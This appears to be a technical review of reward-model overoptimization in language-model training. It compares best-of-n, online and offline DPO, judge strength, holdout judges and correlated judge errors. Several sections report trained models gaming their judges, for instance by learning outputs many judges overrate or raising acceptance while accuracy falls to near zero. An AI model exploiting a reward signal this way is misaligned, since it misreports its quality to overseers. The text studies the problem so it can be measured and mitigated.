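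They found no satisfactory formula for the judged gain, which kept rising and eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$. If we treat it as exactly proportional, with slope $\gamma$, the ratio of true to judged gain for best-of-n is $(\alpha - \beta d)/\gamma$. This ratio falls steadily from $\alpha/\gamma$ and has halved by the time true gain peaks. If a team measures a ratio of 0.5 under very mild selection and then raises n until true gain peaks, the judged gain is still twice the true gain under the Gaussian formula, but four times the true gain on this curve.

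Gao and colleagues attribute the initial gap between the two slopes to Gaussian noise. They think the later decline comes mostly from answers unlike those the judge was trained on, such as overly long ones.

As the judge grew, the decline weakened, with $\beta$ falling smoothly and the peak true gain rising. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size of judge, so a bigger judge helped mainly by delaying the decline. The size of the model being trained mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true gain peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between judged and true scores was nearly the same.

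More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of data.

### How much true gain the preference data can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* provides a formula. For normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, it combines the ceilings from KL divergence and from training data into one:

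$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

True gain can grow roughly as the square root of the KL budget $K$ or of $\log M$, whichever is smaller, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the share $p$ of all possible answers that suit a given prompt were 1%, 600 comparisons would cap the gain at 2.3 standard deviations of quality, and 300,000 would raise the cap only to 4.2. The number of comparisons becomes a tighter limit than the KL budget when $K$ exceeds about 2.6 nats with 600 comparisons, or about 8.7 nats with 300,000.

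The proof derives each limit separately. For the KL limit, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under the new policy is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Setting $f$ to $t$ times an answer's quality above the mean gives

$$\text{true gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for any positive $t$. The best choice of $t$ makes the right-hand side $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

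For the data limit, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, about $2pM$ of which suit the prompt. Choosing any other answer is no better than choosing at random, so a policy can at best pick the best of about $2pM$ normal draws. The expected maximum of that many draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

For large $K$ and $M$, a team can get within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling. It can use its comparisons on every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which ranks them completely, and then choose the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. Noisy labels don't change the ceiling, but getting near it may take more data.

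To test the formula, the paper uses a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and weaker judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The starting model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons in all. Each size of weaker judge had ten versions, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each version then selected among n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and the paper reports the highest average gold score at any n.

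For the smallest judge, the predicted curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true gain. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. For the two larger judges, the predicted curve fit significantly better than all three alternatives.

The paper also tested labels drawn at random with probabilities set by the difference in gold scores, and 33.6% of these disagreed with the noise-free labels. The predicted form still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller judges, although $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest. The experiments clearly show steeply diminishing returns to extra data, but their evidence for the square root is weaker.

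Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts. The best n was also chosen after the fact using the gold scores, which a team without a gold judge couldn't do. The gold scores for individual prompts were not quite normally distributed, so the good fit doesn't confirm the Gaussian assumption.

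None of these experiments trained a model against the judge. A second set of experiments reweighted the same 8,192 answers to match the ideal result of KL-penalized training, instead of using best-of-n, and the fits were nearly identical. But a trained model can produce answers that the starting model would almost never write.

The theorem also assumes that the team chooses its pairs without knowing anything about their quality, so it doesn't cover a team that keeps collecting human labels on the answers its latest model favours. But in this model, online training against a fixed judge wouldn't raise the ceiling, even with a million newly labelled pairs, because the judge's labels contain no information about true quality beyond what went into the judge.

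### What happens when a model is trained

Most of the later experiments that trained models also found that true quality can fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on a fixed set of summary comparisons, using DPO, IPO and a third offline method. These methods have no separate judge, so there was no judged gain to compare. They estimated true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to those in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted it well. Under weak KL constraints, the win rate peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. It fell less with IPO than with DPO, and with IPO on the largest model it fell little or not at all.

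Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran the experiment with online DPO on creative writing. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. They reported Elo ratings, which convert to win rates but have a separate scale for each judge, so one judge's ratings can't be subtracted from another's. In one run, the model's rating rose from 1808 to 1972 under the training judge between steps 320 and 460, but fell from 803 to 502 under the gold judge. These changes imply that the step-460 model would beat the step-320 model 72% of the time under the training judge and 15% under the gold judge.

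Most of their runs were less extreme. Across eight matched settings, models finished an average of 60 Elo points below their peak when trained with judges that gave only a verdict, and 130 points below when the judges reasoned first. Larger judges generally produced better models, even when the judge was bigger than the model it was training.

These runs are also evidence against using a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set to predict how well it holds up under selection. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two judges with the same test loss would hold up equally well, whatever their size and data. But in the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the judges that reasoned before judging were more accurate on human-written stories at every size, yet produced a lower peak gold rating in seven of the eight settings. An intermediate version of one judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a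 better model than a later version with 82.3%. The two types of judge were trained by different methods, so the reasoning may not have caused the lower peaks.

The decline can be avoided. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human disagreement and trained five judges that differed only in their random seeds. Best-of-n showed no decline up to 12,500 candidates when they scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, but it did decline when they used the average.

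### When the ratio holds and when true gain flattens or falls

A judge's imperfection doesn't determine the shape of the curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists four possibilities for true quality: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show how to tell them apart for best-of-n. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers whose score ranks above a share $u$ of the starting model's answers. Using the same density of ranks as in the KL formula, the expected quality of the chosen answer is

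$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As n grows, the integral depends increasingly on the top of the ranking. At n = 64, half of the winners come from about the top 1% of answers. Quality under best-of-n can fall only if $Q$ falls somewhere, that is, if some higher-scored answers are worse on average than lower-scored ones.

The constant ratio requires normally distributed quality as well as normally distributed errors. Real quality often has an upper limit, since a solution to a mathematics problem can't be better than correct. Gui and colleagues work out what happens with such a limit as n grows indefinitely:

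| Judge's errors | Where true quality ends up |
|---|---|
| Normal | At the best possible quality |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | On a plateau below the best |
| Heavy-tailed | Back at the starting average |
| Normal, but more variable for bad answers | Possibly below the starting average |

Even in the first row, the ratio eventually falls, because true gain approaches its limit while judged gain keeps growing. The third row agrees with what Kwa and colleagues proved for scores above a rising threshold. In the last row, an extremely high score most likely belongs to the kind of answer with the most variable errors, so strong selection will favour bad answers if their errors vary most. In a simulation of this case, selection eventually did harm even though the judge ranked answers with 83% accuracy.

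Declines in true quality seem uncommon when quality means a checkable correct answer. Gui and colleagues used four reward models to choose among up to 256 solutions to problems from two mathematics benchmarks. When the reward models scored the question and answer together, correctness never fell by a statistically significant amount. The clearest failure came when one reward model scored answers without the questions. Correctness then peaked at four candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. In a wider test, with 65 combinations of task and reward model but only 32 answers per prompt, declines were rare and all involved writing code.

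These results are reassuring about overoptimization but are weaker evidence about overstatement. Correctness can rise up to n = 256 while the judged gain rises much faster, so a team still needs to measure the ratio at the selection strength it uses, not just at a small n. For example, a judge's flaw that affects only the top 0.1% of answers can change the average quality of best-of-16 by at most 1.6% of the range between the worst and best possible answers, but can change that of best-of-1,000 by up to 63%.

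## How to compare online and offline training fairly

If a fixed share of every judged gain is real, as in the Gaussian case, whichever method gains more also overstates its gain by more. If that share is two-thirds, for example, an offline run with a judged gain of 0.9 points overstates its gain by 0.3 points, and an online run with a judged gain of 1.8 points overstates its gain by 0.6, only because its gain is larger. Someone deciding whether to believe a gain needs to know whether the real share is smaller in online training.

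No published experiment seems to have compared how much online and offline training inflate estimated preference gains. Several have compared the quality of the resulting models, and online training usually produces the better one. But a better model can still have a more inflated estimate of its gain, so these results don't show which kind of training causes more inflation.

### What has to be equal

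Online and offline projects usually differ in more than where their answers come from. An online run gets its labels from a learned judge, while an offline dataset may contain human labels. Online IPO takes the better of two answers, while a popular offline recipe takes the best and worst of five. Offline runs also take less compute, so a team may try many settings and keep the one with the highest judged score. Any of these differences can change how much the gain is overstated, separately from any effect of online sampling.

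For a fair comparison, it is especially important that the same judge labels the answers in both runs. Suppose a team trains one model offline on human labels and another online against a reward model, then scores both with that reward model. The reward model was the selecting judge for the online model but is a holdout judge for the offline one, so its errors will inflate the online gain more.

Both runs also need to have been optimized to the same extent. KL divergence measures this imperfectly, so it is worth comparing true gains at equal judged gain as well, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The judged gain is also often the only figure a reader has.

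### Why online training might overstate more

An offline dataset contains a fixed set of the judge's mistakes, while an online run can keep adding new ones. If a judge overrates answers that begin by praising the question, some winners in an offline dataset will do this, and the model will learn to do it more often. In an online run, the model's next answers will then contain more praise, the judge will prefer the ones with the most, and the cycle will repeat. The model can end up giving more effusive answers than the starting model ever would have, and nobody has checked the judge on answers like these.

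Each round selects only mildly, but selection compounds across rounds. If a judge always gives a particular answer the same score, and the model perfectly imitates the better of two answers in each round, ten rounds select as strongly as best-of-1,024.

In their study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues list this as one of two common explanations for why reinforcement learning goes wrong. Training keeps querying the judge about answers unlike those it learned from, and it may score poor ones highly. (The other explanation is that the judge has learned a misleading correlation, which could affect an offline dataset just as easily.)

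There is some direct evidence that judges get worse as an online run proceeds. Tang and colleagues took pairs of answers from ten points in an online run and checked how often the training judge agreed with the gold judge. Agreement fell as the model moved away from the data on which the judge had trained, which they think partly explains why quality eventually declined. But some of the fall may be less worrying. If a later model's two answers are closer in quality, they are harder to rank, and ranking them wrongly matters less.

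### Why it might not

Online training can also correct itself. If it pushes the model toward bad answers that the judge can recognize, those answers appear in the next batch and the judge gives them low scores. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that online updates can expose ranking failures that are harder to see with fixed comparisons, though only among answers the model produces.

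Offline training gets no such feedback, and its data can leave much of the model's behavior undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The dataset compares answers 1 and 2 twice, and each wins once. Any model that assigns answers 1 and 2 equal probability minimizes the DPO loss. This includes a model that produces each of them half the time, but also one that almost always produces answer 3, which never appears in the data.

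Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why an offline model might drift toward such answers. Write $\rho$ for the amount by which training has raised the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. The IPO loss expands to

$$\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 = \rho^2 - \frac{\rho}{\tau} + \text{constant}$$

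The term $-\rho/\tau$ raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and $\rho^2$ limits how far the model moves. (The DPO loss has the same two terms when $\rho$ is small.) How well $\rho^2$ limits this movement depends on where the answers come from. If the current model wrote both answers, the average gradient of $\rho^2$ is a multiple of the gradient of the KL divergence, so online IPO has a built-in KL penalty.

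If the starting model wrote the answers, this holds only near the start of training. As the model moves away from that starting point, the gradient gains an extra term that shifts probability from the recorded answers, both winners and losers, to unlabelled answers.

As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues give a recorded pair more weight if its answers have become more likely under the current model, and they cap the weights to keep training stable. They report that this reduces overoptimization, especially when the restraint on the model is weak. Since the answers and labels stay the same, the result supports their explanation.

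This helps explain why offline training might produce a worse model, but a worse model won't necessarily get an inflated score from the judge. Offline training moves a model toward unlabelled answers more or less by accident, whereas online training moves it toward answers the judge scores highly. If the offline model starts to ramble, a decent judge will give it lower scores, and the judged gain will fall along with the true gain. Offline training could therefore damage quality more than online training does and still inflate the estimated gain less.

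A model trained offline can also inflate a judge's score by exaggerating a simple feature, such as length. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well an answer's length alone predicted how much training had changed the answer's probability. Length predicted more of the change in smaller models and in models with tighter KL limits. If the judge that labels an offline dataset scores long answers higher, the model may learn to write answers longer than any of the preferred answers in the dataset.

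### The controlled comparison of 2024

In the best-known comparison of the two methods, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter gold judge on human comparisons and used it to relabel the training data. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on those labels. In the online runs, they first trained a judge of the same size on the labels, then trained the model against that judge. They did this on four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from a chatbot arena.

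The gold judge then compared the models with a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. On all four datasets, the models' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, for both online and offline training. Online training had the higher peak on every dataset, by a wide margin for summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two. It also generally had a higher win rate at the same divergence.

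If anything, the set-up favoured offline training. Tang and colleagues pooled results from many offline settings but used only one online setting. The offline runs also learned from the gold judge's own labels, while the online runs relied on a smaller judge that imitated those labels.

The gold judge's win rate measures true performance, but Tang and colleagues never report the training judge's estimate of the gain. Their curves therefore can't show how much that estimate overstated the gain from either method, or whether it overstated one more than the other.

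They went on to test five explanations for the online advantage:

1. **Online training sees a wider range of answers.** They saved every pair and label from an online run and trained an offline model on them in shuffled order. In the original order, this would have reproduced the online run exactly. After full shuffling, the offline model did little better than before, except on the arena data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the very latest version of the model.
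2. **The recorded answers are too poor.** They replaced them with answers from a finished online model, again labelled by the gold judge. The resulting model was only slightly better than the starting model. It helped more to have at least one answer in each pair come from the starting model.
3. **Offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad.** The opposite was true on the recorded pairs. Offline models ranked 60–70% of them correctly and online models slightly under half, yet the online models wrote better answers.
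4. **The loss function is to blame.** They tried simply imitating the winner of each pair. Online training kept its advantage except on the arena data, but this time the shuffled online data did about as well as the online run.
5. **The models are too small.** With models of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap narrowed slowly but did not close.

The third result is that an offline model's accuracy on its own preference data rises during training but is a poor measure of the quality of what the model writes. Teams can easily mistake this rise for a gain. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found little or no relationship between this accuracy and the win rate for DPO.

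In the shuffling test, the online run and its shuffled replay contain the same answers and labels, and therefore the same judge errors, in a different order. If Tang and colleagues had also recorded the training judge's win rate for each, they could have seen whether the order of the data affects how much of a judged gain is real.

### Replications and a partial reversal

Later work with larger models mostly supports the finding that online training produces better models. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the best- and worst-scored answers to each prompt. The same reward model scored the answers in every run and chose the final checkpoint. The runs differed in how often they switched to the latest version of the model to generate answers, from never (offline) to every step (online).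 Two GPT-4 judges not used for selection then scored the resulting models on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Gain over the starting model (points) | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4-1106 | 25.9 | 55.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o | 17.0 | 38.8 |
| Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4-1106 | 7.4 | 30.8 |
| Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o | 10.4 | 22.6 |

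Online training gained at least twice as much as offline training in every row. Updating the model that wrote the answers only every ten steps worked nearly as well on most of these measures, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling is harmless. The size of the online advantage depends on the judge, however. On Arena-Hard, the online gain was about four times the offline gain with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but only about twice with GPT-4o.

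The same paper's mathematics experiments suggest that the online advantage does not come entirely from a shared bias among judges toward the outputs of online training. In these experiments, a program compared each final answer with a known solution, which leaves little room for judge error. On the Math500 benchmark, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO and to between 57% and 59% with the online and partly online methods.

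Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the better source of training data depends on the starting model. They trained three models with DPO, either on recorded answers from an existing dataset or on answers the model had just written. PairRM, a small ranking model, labelled both kinds. The model's own answers worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but recorded answers worked better for Zephyr, a weaker model, and for Phi-2, which hardly improved with either.

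After one round on recorded answers, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3.0 from additional recorded answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied data and only later benefits from its own output. For such a model, offline training would look better than online training in a short comparison and worse in a long one.

AlpacaEval 2 reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. The difference between the reported gains on the two measures roughly indicates how much of the raw gain comes from length and may therefore be overstatement.

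| Model | Training answers | Change in answer length | Raw gain (points) | Length-controlled gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Recorded | −17% | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3 | Own | +5% | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3 | Own, two rounds | +29% | 26.1 | 19.9 |
| Zephyr | Recorded | +131% | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| Zephyr | Own | +55% | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Zephyr | Recorded, then own | +213% | 32.6 | 25.2 |

In these runs, inflation went with large gains and longer answers, whether the model trained on its own answers or on recorded ones. The largest raw gains, in the third and last rows, both involve the model's own answers, and both shrink by about a quarter after the adjustment for length. But in Zephyr's first round, training on recorded answers made the model wordier, and the gain shrank by a fifth, while the gain from its own answers hardly changed. The shrinkage is only a rough guide to inflation,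 since some longer answers really are better and PairRM, the selecting judge, did not score the final models.

### Changing how hard the judge selects

These comparisons didn't systematically vary selection strength. Xiao and colleagues did so for offline training, keeping the starting model, prompts and reward model the same. With DPO on best-against-worst pairs, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed as follows:

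| Samples per prompt | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst answers are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart with 5 samples and 5.9 with 400. Going from 5 to 400 samples therefore increased the judged margin in the training data by a factor of about 2.5, but the resulting model got slightly worse.

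Wrong labels probably aren't the reason, since stronger selection makes them rarer in the Gaussian case. The problem was in the losers, and overrated winners didn't seem to do much harm. With 400 samples, Xiao and colleagues kept the best answer as the winner but replaced the worst answer as the loser with one about two standard deviations below the mean, and the win rate rose from 42.0% to 49.1%. When they instead kept the worst answer as the loser and chose a less extreme winner, the win rate fell to 39.4%.

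Xiao and colleagues suggest that a very large difference in reward leaves DPO with little to learn. But the DPO loss uses only which answer won, not the reward model's scores, so this explanation works only if the model being trained learns to reproduce those differences. Alternatively, the lowest-scored of 400 answers may be obviously broken, so a model learns little from training to avoid it. The best-against-worst pairs also had the lowest training loss, as one would expect if they were too easy.

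The outcome here is also measured by a judge, but not the one that chose the pairs. Xiao and colleagues don't report how the selecting judge would have scored the trained models. They report that the average score of the three top-ranked answers rises with the number of samples, and take this as confirmation that those answers are getting better. But top scores rise with sample size under any judge, even one that scores at random, so the result supports their conclusion only if one reward model ranked the answers and another scored them.

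*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on training with fresh answers. The model wrote new answers in each of three rounds, GPT-4o rated them, and DPO trained the model on pairs with a large difference in rating. Varying the number of samples from one to seven changed the final win rate by at most 2.1 points.

Selection strength may still matter online despite this result, because the candidates also included an answer by GPT-4o, so a strong winner was usually available even with one sample. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o also judged the outcome. The experiment therefore measured how the judged gain responds to the number of samples, while Xiao and colleagues measured how a holdout judge's estimate responds, so neither can show how the gap between the two changes.

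### Changing the judge

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the training online and varied the judge. They trained several small language models with online DPO. In each run, the same judge labelled the pairs and was used to measure the win rate over the starting model. As a check, they also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, covering areas such as science questions and common sense.

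The study mainly aimed to compare random pairs with pairs chosen for being informative. The informative pairs brought no consistent benefit, and each cycle of choosing and training took 20 times as long. The pairs were chosen using the model's own probabilities, not the judge's scores, so this didn't change selection strength in the sense used here. The comparison between judges is more useful for studying overstatement.

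For Qwen3-1.7B, trained on random pairs to be harmless, the results were:

| Judge | Judged win rate | Change in benchmark accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model | 98% | −5.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85% | +0.5 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 61% | +1.2 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 60% | 0.0 |

The win rate was highest under the weakest judge, and only that judge's model clearly lost ability. Oh and colleagues also describe models with win rates above 90% under DeBERTa and benchmark drops of more than 10 points. One collapsed model answered a question about what naphthalene does with an unrelated claim that an election hadn't been rigged. For Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2B, the benchmark drops averaged 11.5 and 12.4 points, but the standard deviations across three runs were larger than those averages because some runs collapsed and others barely changed.

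A weak judge didn't always do harm. When the goal was helpfulness, models trained on random pairs with DeBERTa had win rates of 89% to 96%, and their benchmark accuracy rose slightly. Accuracy could also fall with a stronger judge. On a general instruction-following dataset, models trained on random pairs with Skywork lost 9 to 10 points of accuracy on average, again because of occasional collapses. But their average win rates were only 43% to 53%, which wouldn't have suggested that training had gone well. Only the GPT-5 judges had no such collapses.

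The Beaver judge produced the most extreme overstatement. In one run, Gemma-2B's answers to 16 test prompts shrank from an average of about 206 characters until every answer was empty by step 500. Few users would call these harmless but empty answers an improvement, yet the judge still preferred the trained model to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

In these results, the same online procedure produced a sound model with one judge and a useless one with another. If a comparison gives the online run a weaker judge, readers could easily attribute the judge's faults to online sampling. The results don't measure the size of the overstatement, because benchmark accuracy isn't human preference, and they can't show whether online sampling made it worse, because there were no offline runs.

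### An experiment that would separate the causes

Tang and colleagues varied the source of the answers, Xiao and colleagues varied selection strength, and Oh and colleagues varied the judge. An experiment that crossed all three factors could separate their effects, but nobody seems to have published one.

It could start with one model, one set of prompts and one judge, which labels every pair in every run. The runs would then differ in three ways:

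- **Source of answers.** Either the starting model writes them all in advance, or the current model writes them during training.
- **Selection strength.** The judge picks the best of 2, 8 or 32 candidates. The loser is a random one of the others, to avoid the trouble with extreme losers.
- **Judge noise.** The judge's scores either stay as they are or receive random noise that changes with every call.

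The design has 12 combinations. The team would also replay the six online ones in shuffled order to test whether any effect comes from the answers themselves or from their timing. The team would save checkpoints at the same few KL divergences in every run and compare each with the starting model on new prompts. The selecting judge, a holdout judge and human readers would all score the same answers.

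With 1,000 human comparisons per checkpoint, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for a win rate and about 2 for the difference between two runs, so the team would usually detect differences of 5 points or more. Covering the 12 main combinations at one KL divergence would take 12,000 comparisons. The holdout judge could score the remaining checkpoints once the team had checked it against the human results.

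If the overstatement depends only on the judge's reliability and the amount of selection, online and offline models with the same judged gain should have about the same true gain. If online training also pushes the model toward the judge's mistakes, its true gain should be smaller than that of offline training at the same judged gain, and the difference should widen as KL divergence grows. If a shuffled replay overstates the gain as much as the original online run, that would suggest that the answers are the cause. If it overstates the gain less, the timing matters too.

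Per-call noise should reduce the judged and real gains without changing their ratio. In the running example, if imitation is perfect, two-thirds of the trained model's judged gain is real with or without the noise. If the measured ratio changed with the noise, the Gaussian account would be missing something about how models learn from mistaken labels.

A much simpler version would also help. Anyone who repeats the comparison by Tang and colleagues could use the training judge to label the offline data as well as the online data, and record its win rate and the gold judge's at every checkpoint. Until someone does, there is no good reason to discount an online gain by a larger percentage than an offline gain that the same judge selected and measured. A weak judge or a very large judged gain is a better reason to doubt a gain of either kind.

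## How to rescore the result with a judge that did not select it

A team that selected with one judge can measure the result again in four ways. It can call the same judge a second time, test on new prompts, use a different judge, or ask people. In each case it should rescore the starting model's answers as well, since a gain is a difference between two scores. For the judge in the running example, with 16 candidates, the results would be:

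| Measurement | Error removed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | None | 2.50 |
| Same judge, fresh call | Per-call noise | 1.87 |
| Same judge, new prompts | Also persistent errors peculiar to the selected answers | Up to 1.87 |
| Different judge | Per-call noise, and persistent errors the two judges don't share | 1.62 |
| People | All of the judge's errors | 1.25 |

New prompts matter once the team has trained a model or picked a checkpoint. The 1.87 figure assumes that the model imitates the winners perfectly and carries all of the persistent error over to new prompts. If half of the variance in that error came from quirks of individual answers, which don't carry over, the gain would be 1.56.

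The figure for a different judge assumes that its persistent errors are as large as the first judge's and have a correlation of 0.6 with them, and that one of its points is worth the same amount of quality. In general, with correlation $\rho$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_{b'}$ for the second judge's persistent error,

$$\text{reported gain} = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_b\,\sigma_{b'}}{S}\,k(n)$$

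The holdout judge removes 0.88 of the 1.25 points of overstatement and leaves 0.37. If its correlation with the selecting judge were 1, it would do no better than a second call to that judge. Averaging many holdout judges doesn't reduce the remaining overstatement. If each has a correlation of 0.6 with the selecting judge, the expected estimate from each is 1.62, and so is the expected average.

A judge stops being a holdout judge once someone uses its scores to choose. If a team drops a checkpoint because the holdout judge scored it badly, the team now has two judges that influenced the selection.

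### How much error judges share

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes by checking their verdicts on pairs of answers against trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right far more often, 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The average correlation was about the same for leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

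So a team that selects with one leading model shouldn't assume that another company's leading model is an independent check. Leading and open-weight judges had an error correlation of only 0.07, which is a reason to use a very different kind of model as the holdout judge. But the open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, and their many random mistakes may explain some of the low correlation. These correlations are also between right-or-wrong verdicts, so they aren't direct estimates of $\rho$ in the formula above.

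Shared errors limit what a panel of judges can add. If $m$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their combined verdicts are about as informative as those of $m/(1+(m-1)\bar\rho)$ independent judges. By this formula, the ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and on similar tasks. On the main dataset the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the majority vote on that dataset and better on the other two.

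Counting several judges' votes on the same pair as separate evidence makes a gain look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs from one part of a benchmark. In 28% of these samples, a difference was statistically significant when they counted each judge's vote separately but not when they counted each pair once.

The holdout judge should also differ from the model it evaluates. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. If the model makes a mistake the judge would also make, the judge marks the answer correct.

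### When training finds answers that many judges overrate

The formula treats $\rho$ as fixed, but training can raise it. A model that keeps optimizing against one judge may produce answers that other judges overrate too, even if the judges' errors on ordinary answers are only weakly correlated.

This seems to have happened in an experiment that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller judges to predict the 0-to-9 scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used reinforcement learning to train three language models against the smaller judges. By the end, the smaller judges gave most of the models nearly the maximum score on 1,000 held-out prompts, so testing on new prompts with the same judges would not have revealed the problem.

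Some training judges gave a score immediately. Models trained against these judges eventually got lower scores from the gold judge, which revealed the decline as a holdout judge should. Larger training judges delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

Models trained against other judges, which reasoned before scoring, kept improving under the gold judge, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one such model and found that it had learned to produce outputs that judges overrate. The same model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares the answers, and it ranked above Gemini 2.5. Two holdout judges with different prompts and scoring methods had therefore measured a large gain that the outputs contradicted.

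The reasoning judges had learned partly by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, the trained models again lost ground under the gold judge. This suggests that the reasoning judges had copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, and that the models then learned to exploit them. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. (GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may have weaknesses in common anyway.)

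A low score from a holdout judge is good evidence that a gain was inflated. A high score is weaker evidence that the gain was real, and it becomes weaker still the more the model has been optimized.

Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test, because a program can check the final answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model was kept from writing out its reasoning, so it was usually wrong. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. The share of wrong answers accepted by judges from other model families also rose, from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Even for a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all did, the share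 rose from 44% to 55%.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on the same problems against separate, unchanging judges, in 12 combinations of model and judge. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, in one case from 57% to 91%. But no combination gained more than 0.04 in average accuracy on held-out problems, and accuracy often fell. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy dropped from 0.33 to 0.02.

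Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by 0.054, so that model could have improved with the same training. The smaller model's gain was too small to distinguish from zero, so the judges may not be the reason for its lack of progress.

Judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions before training tended to be fooled less late in training. Wang measured how far each judge was fooled as the share of wrong answers it now accepted, among those it would once have rejected. The correlation between this share and the judge's ability before training was −0.69. The share still varied widely among judges of similar size, from 0.37 for a Qwen judge to 0.85 for an OLMo one.

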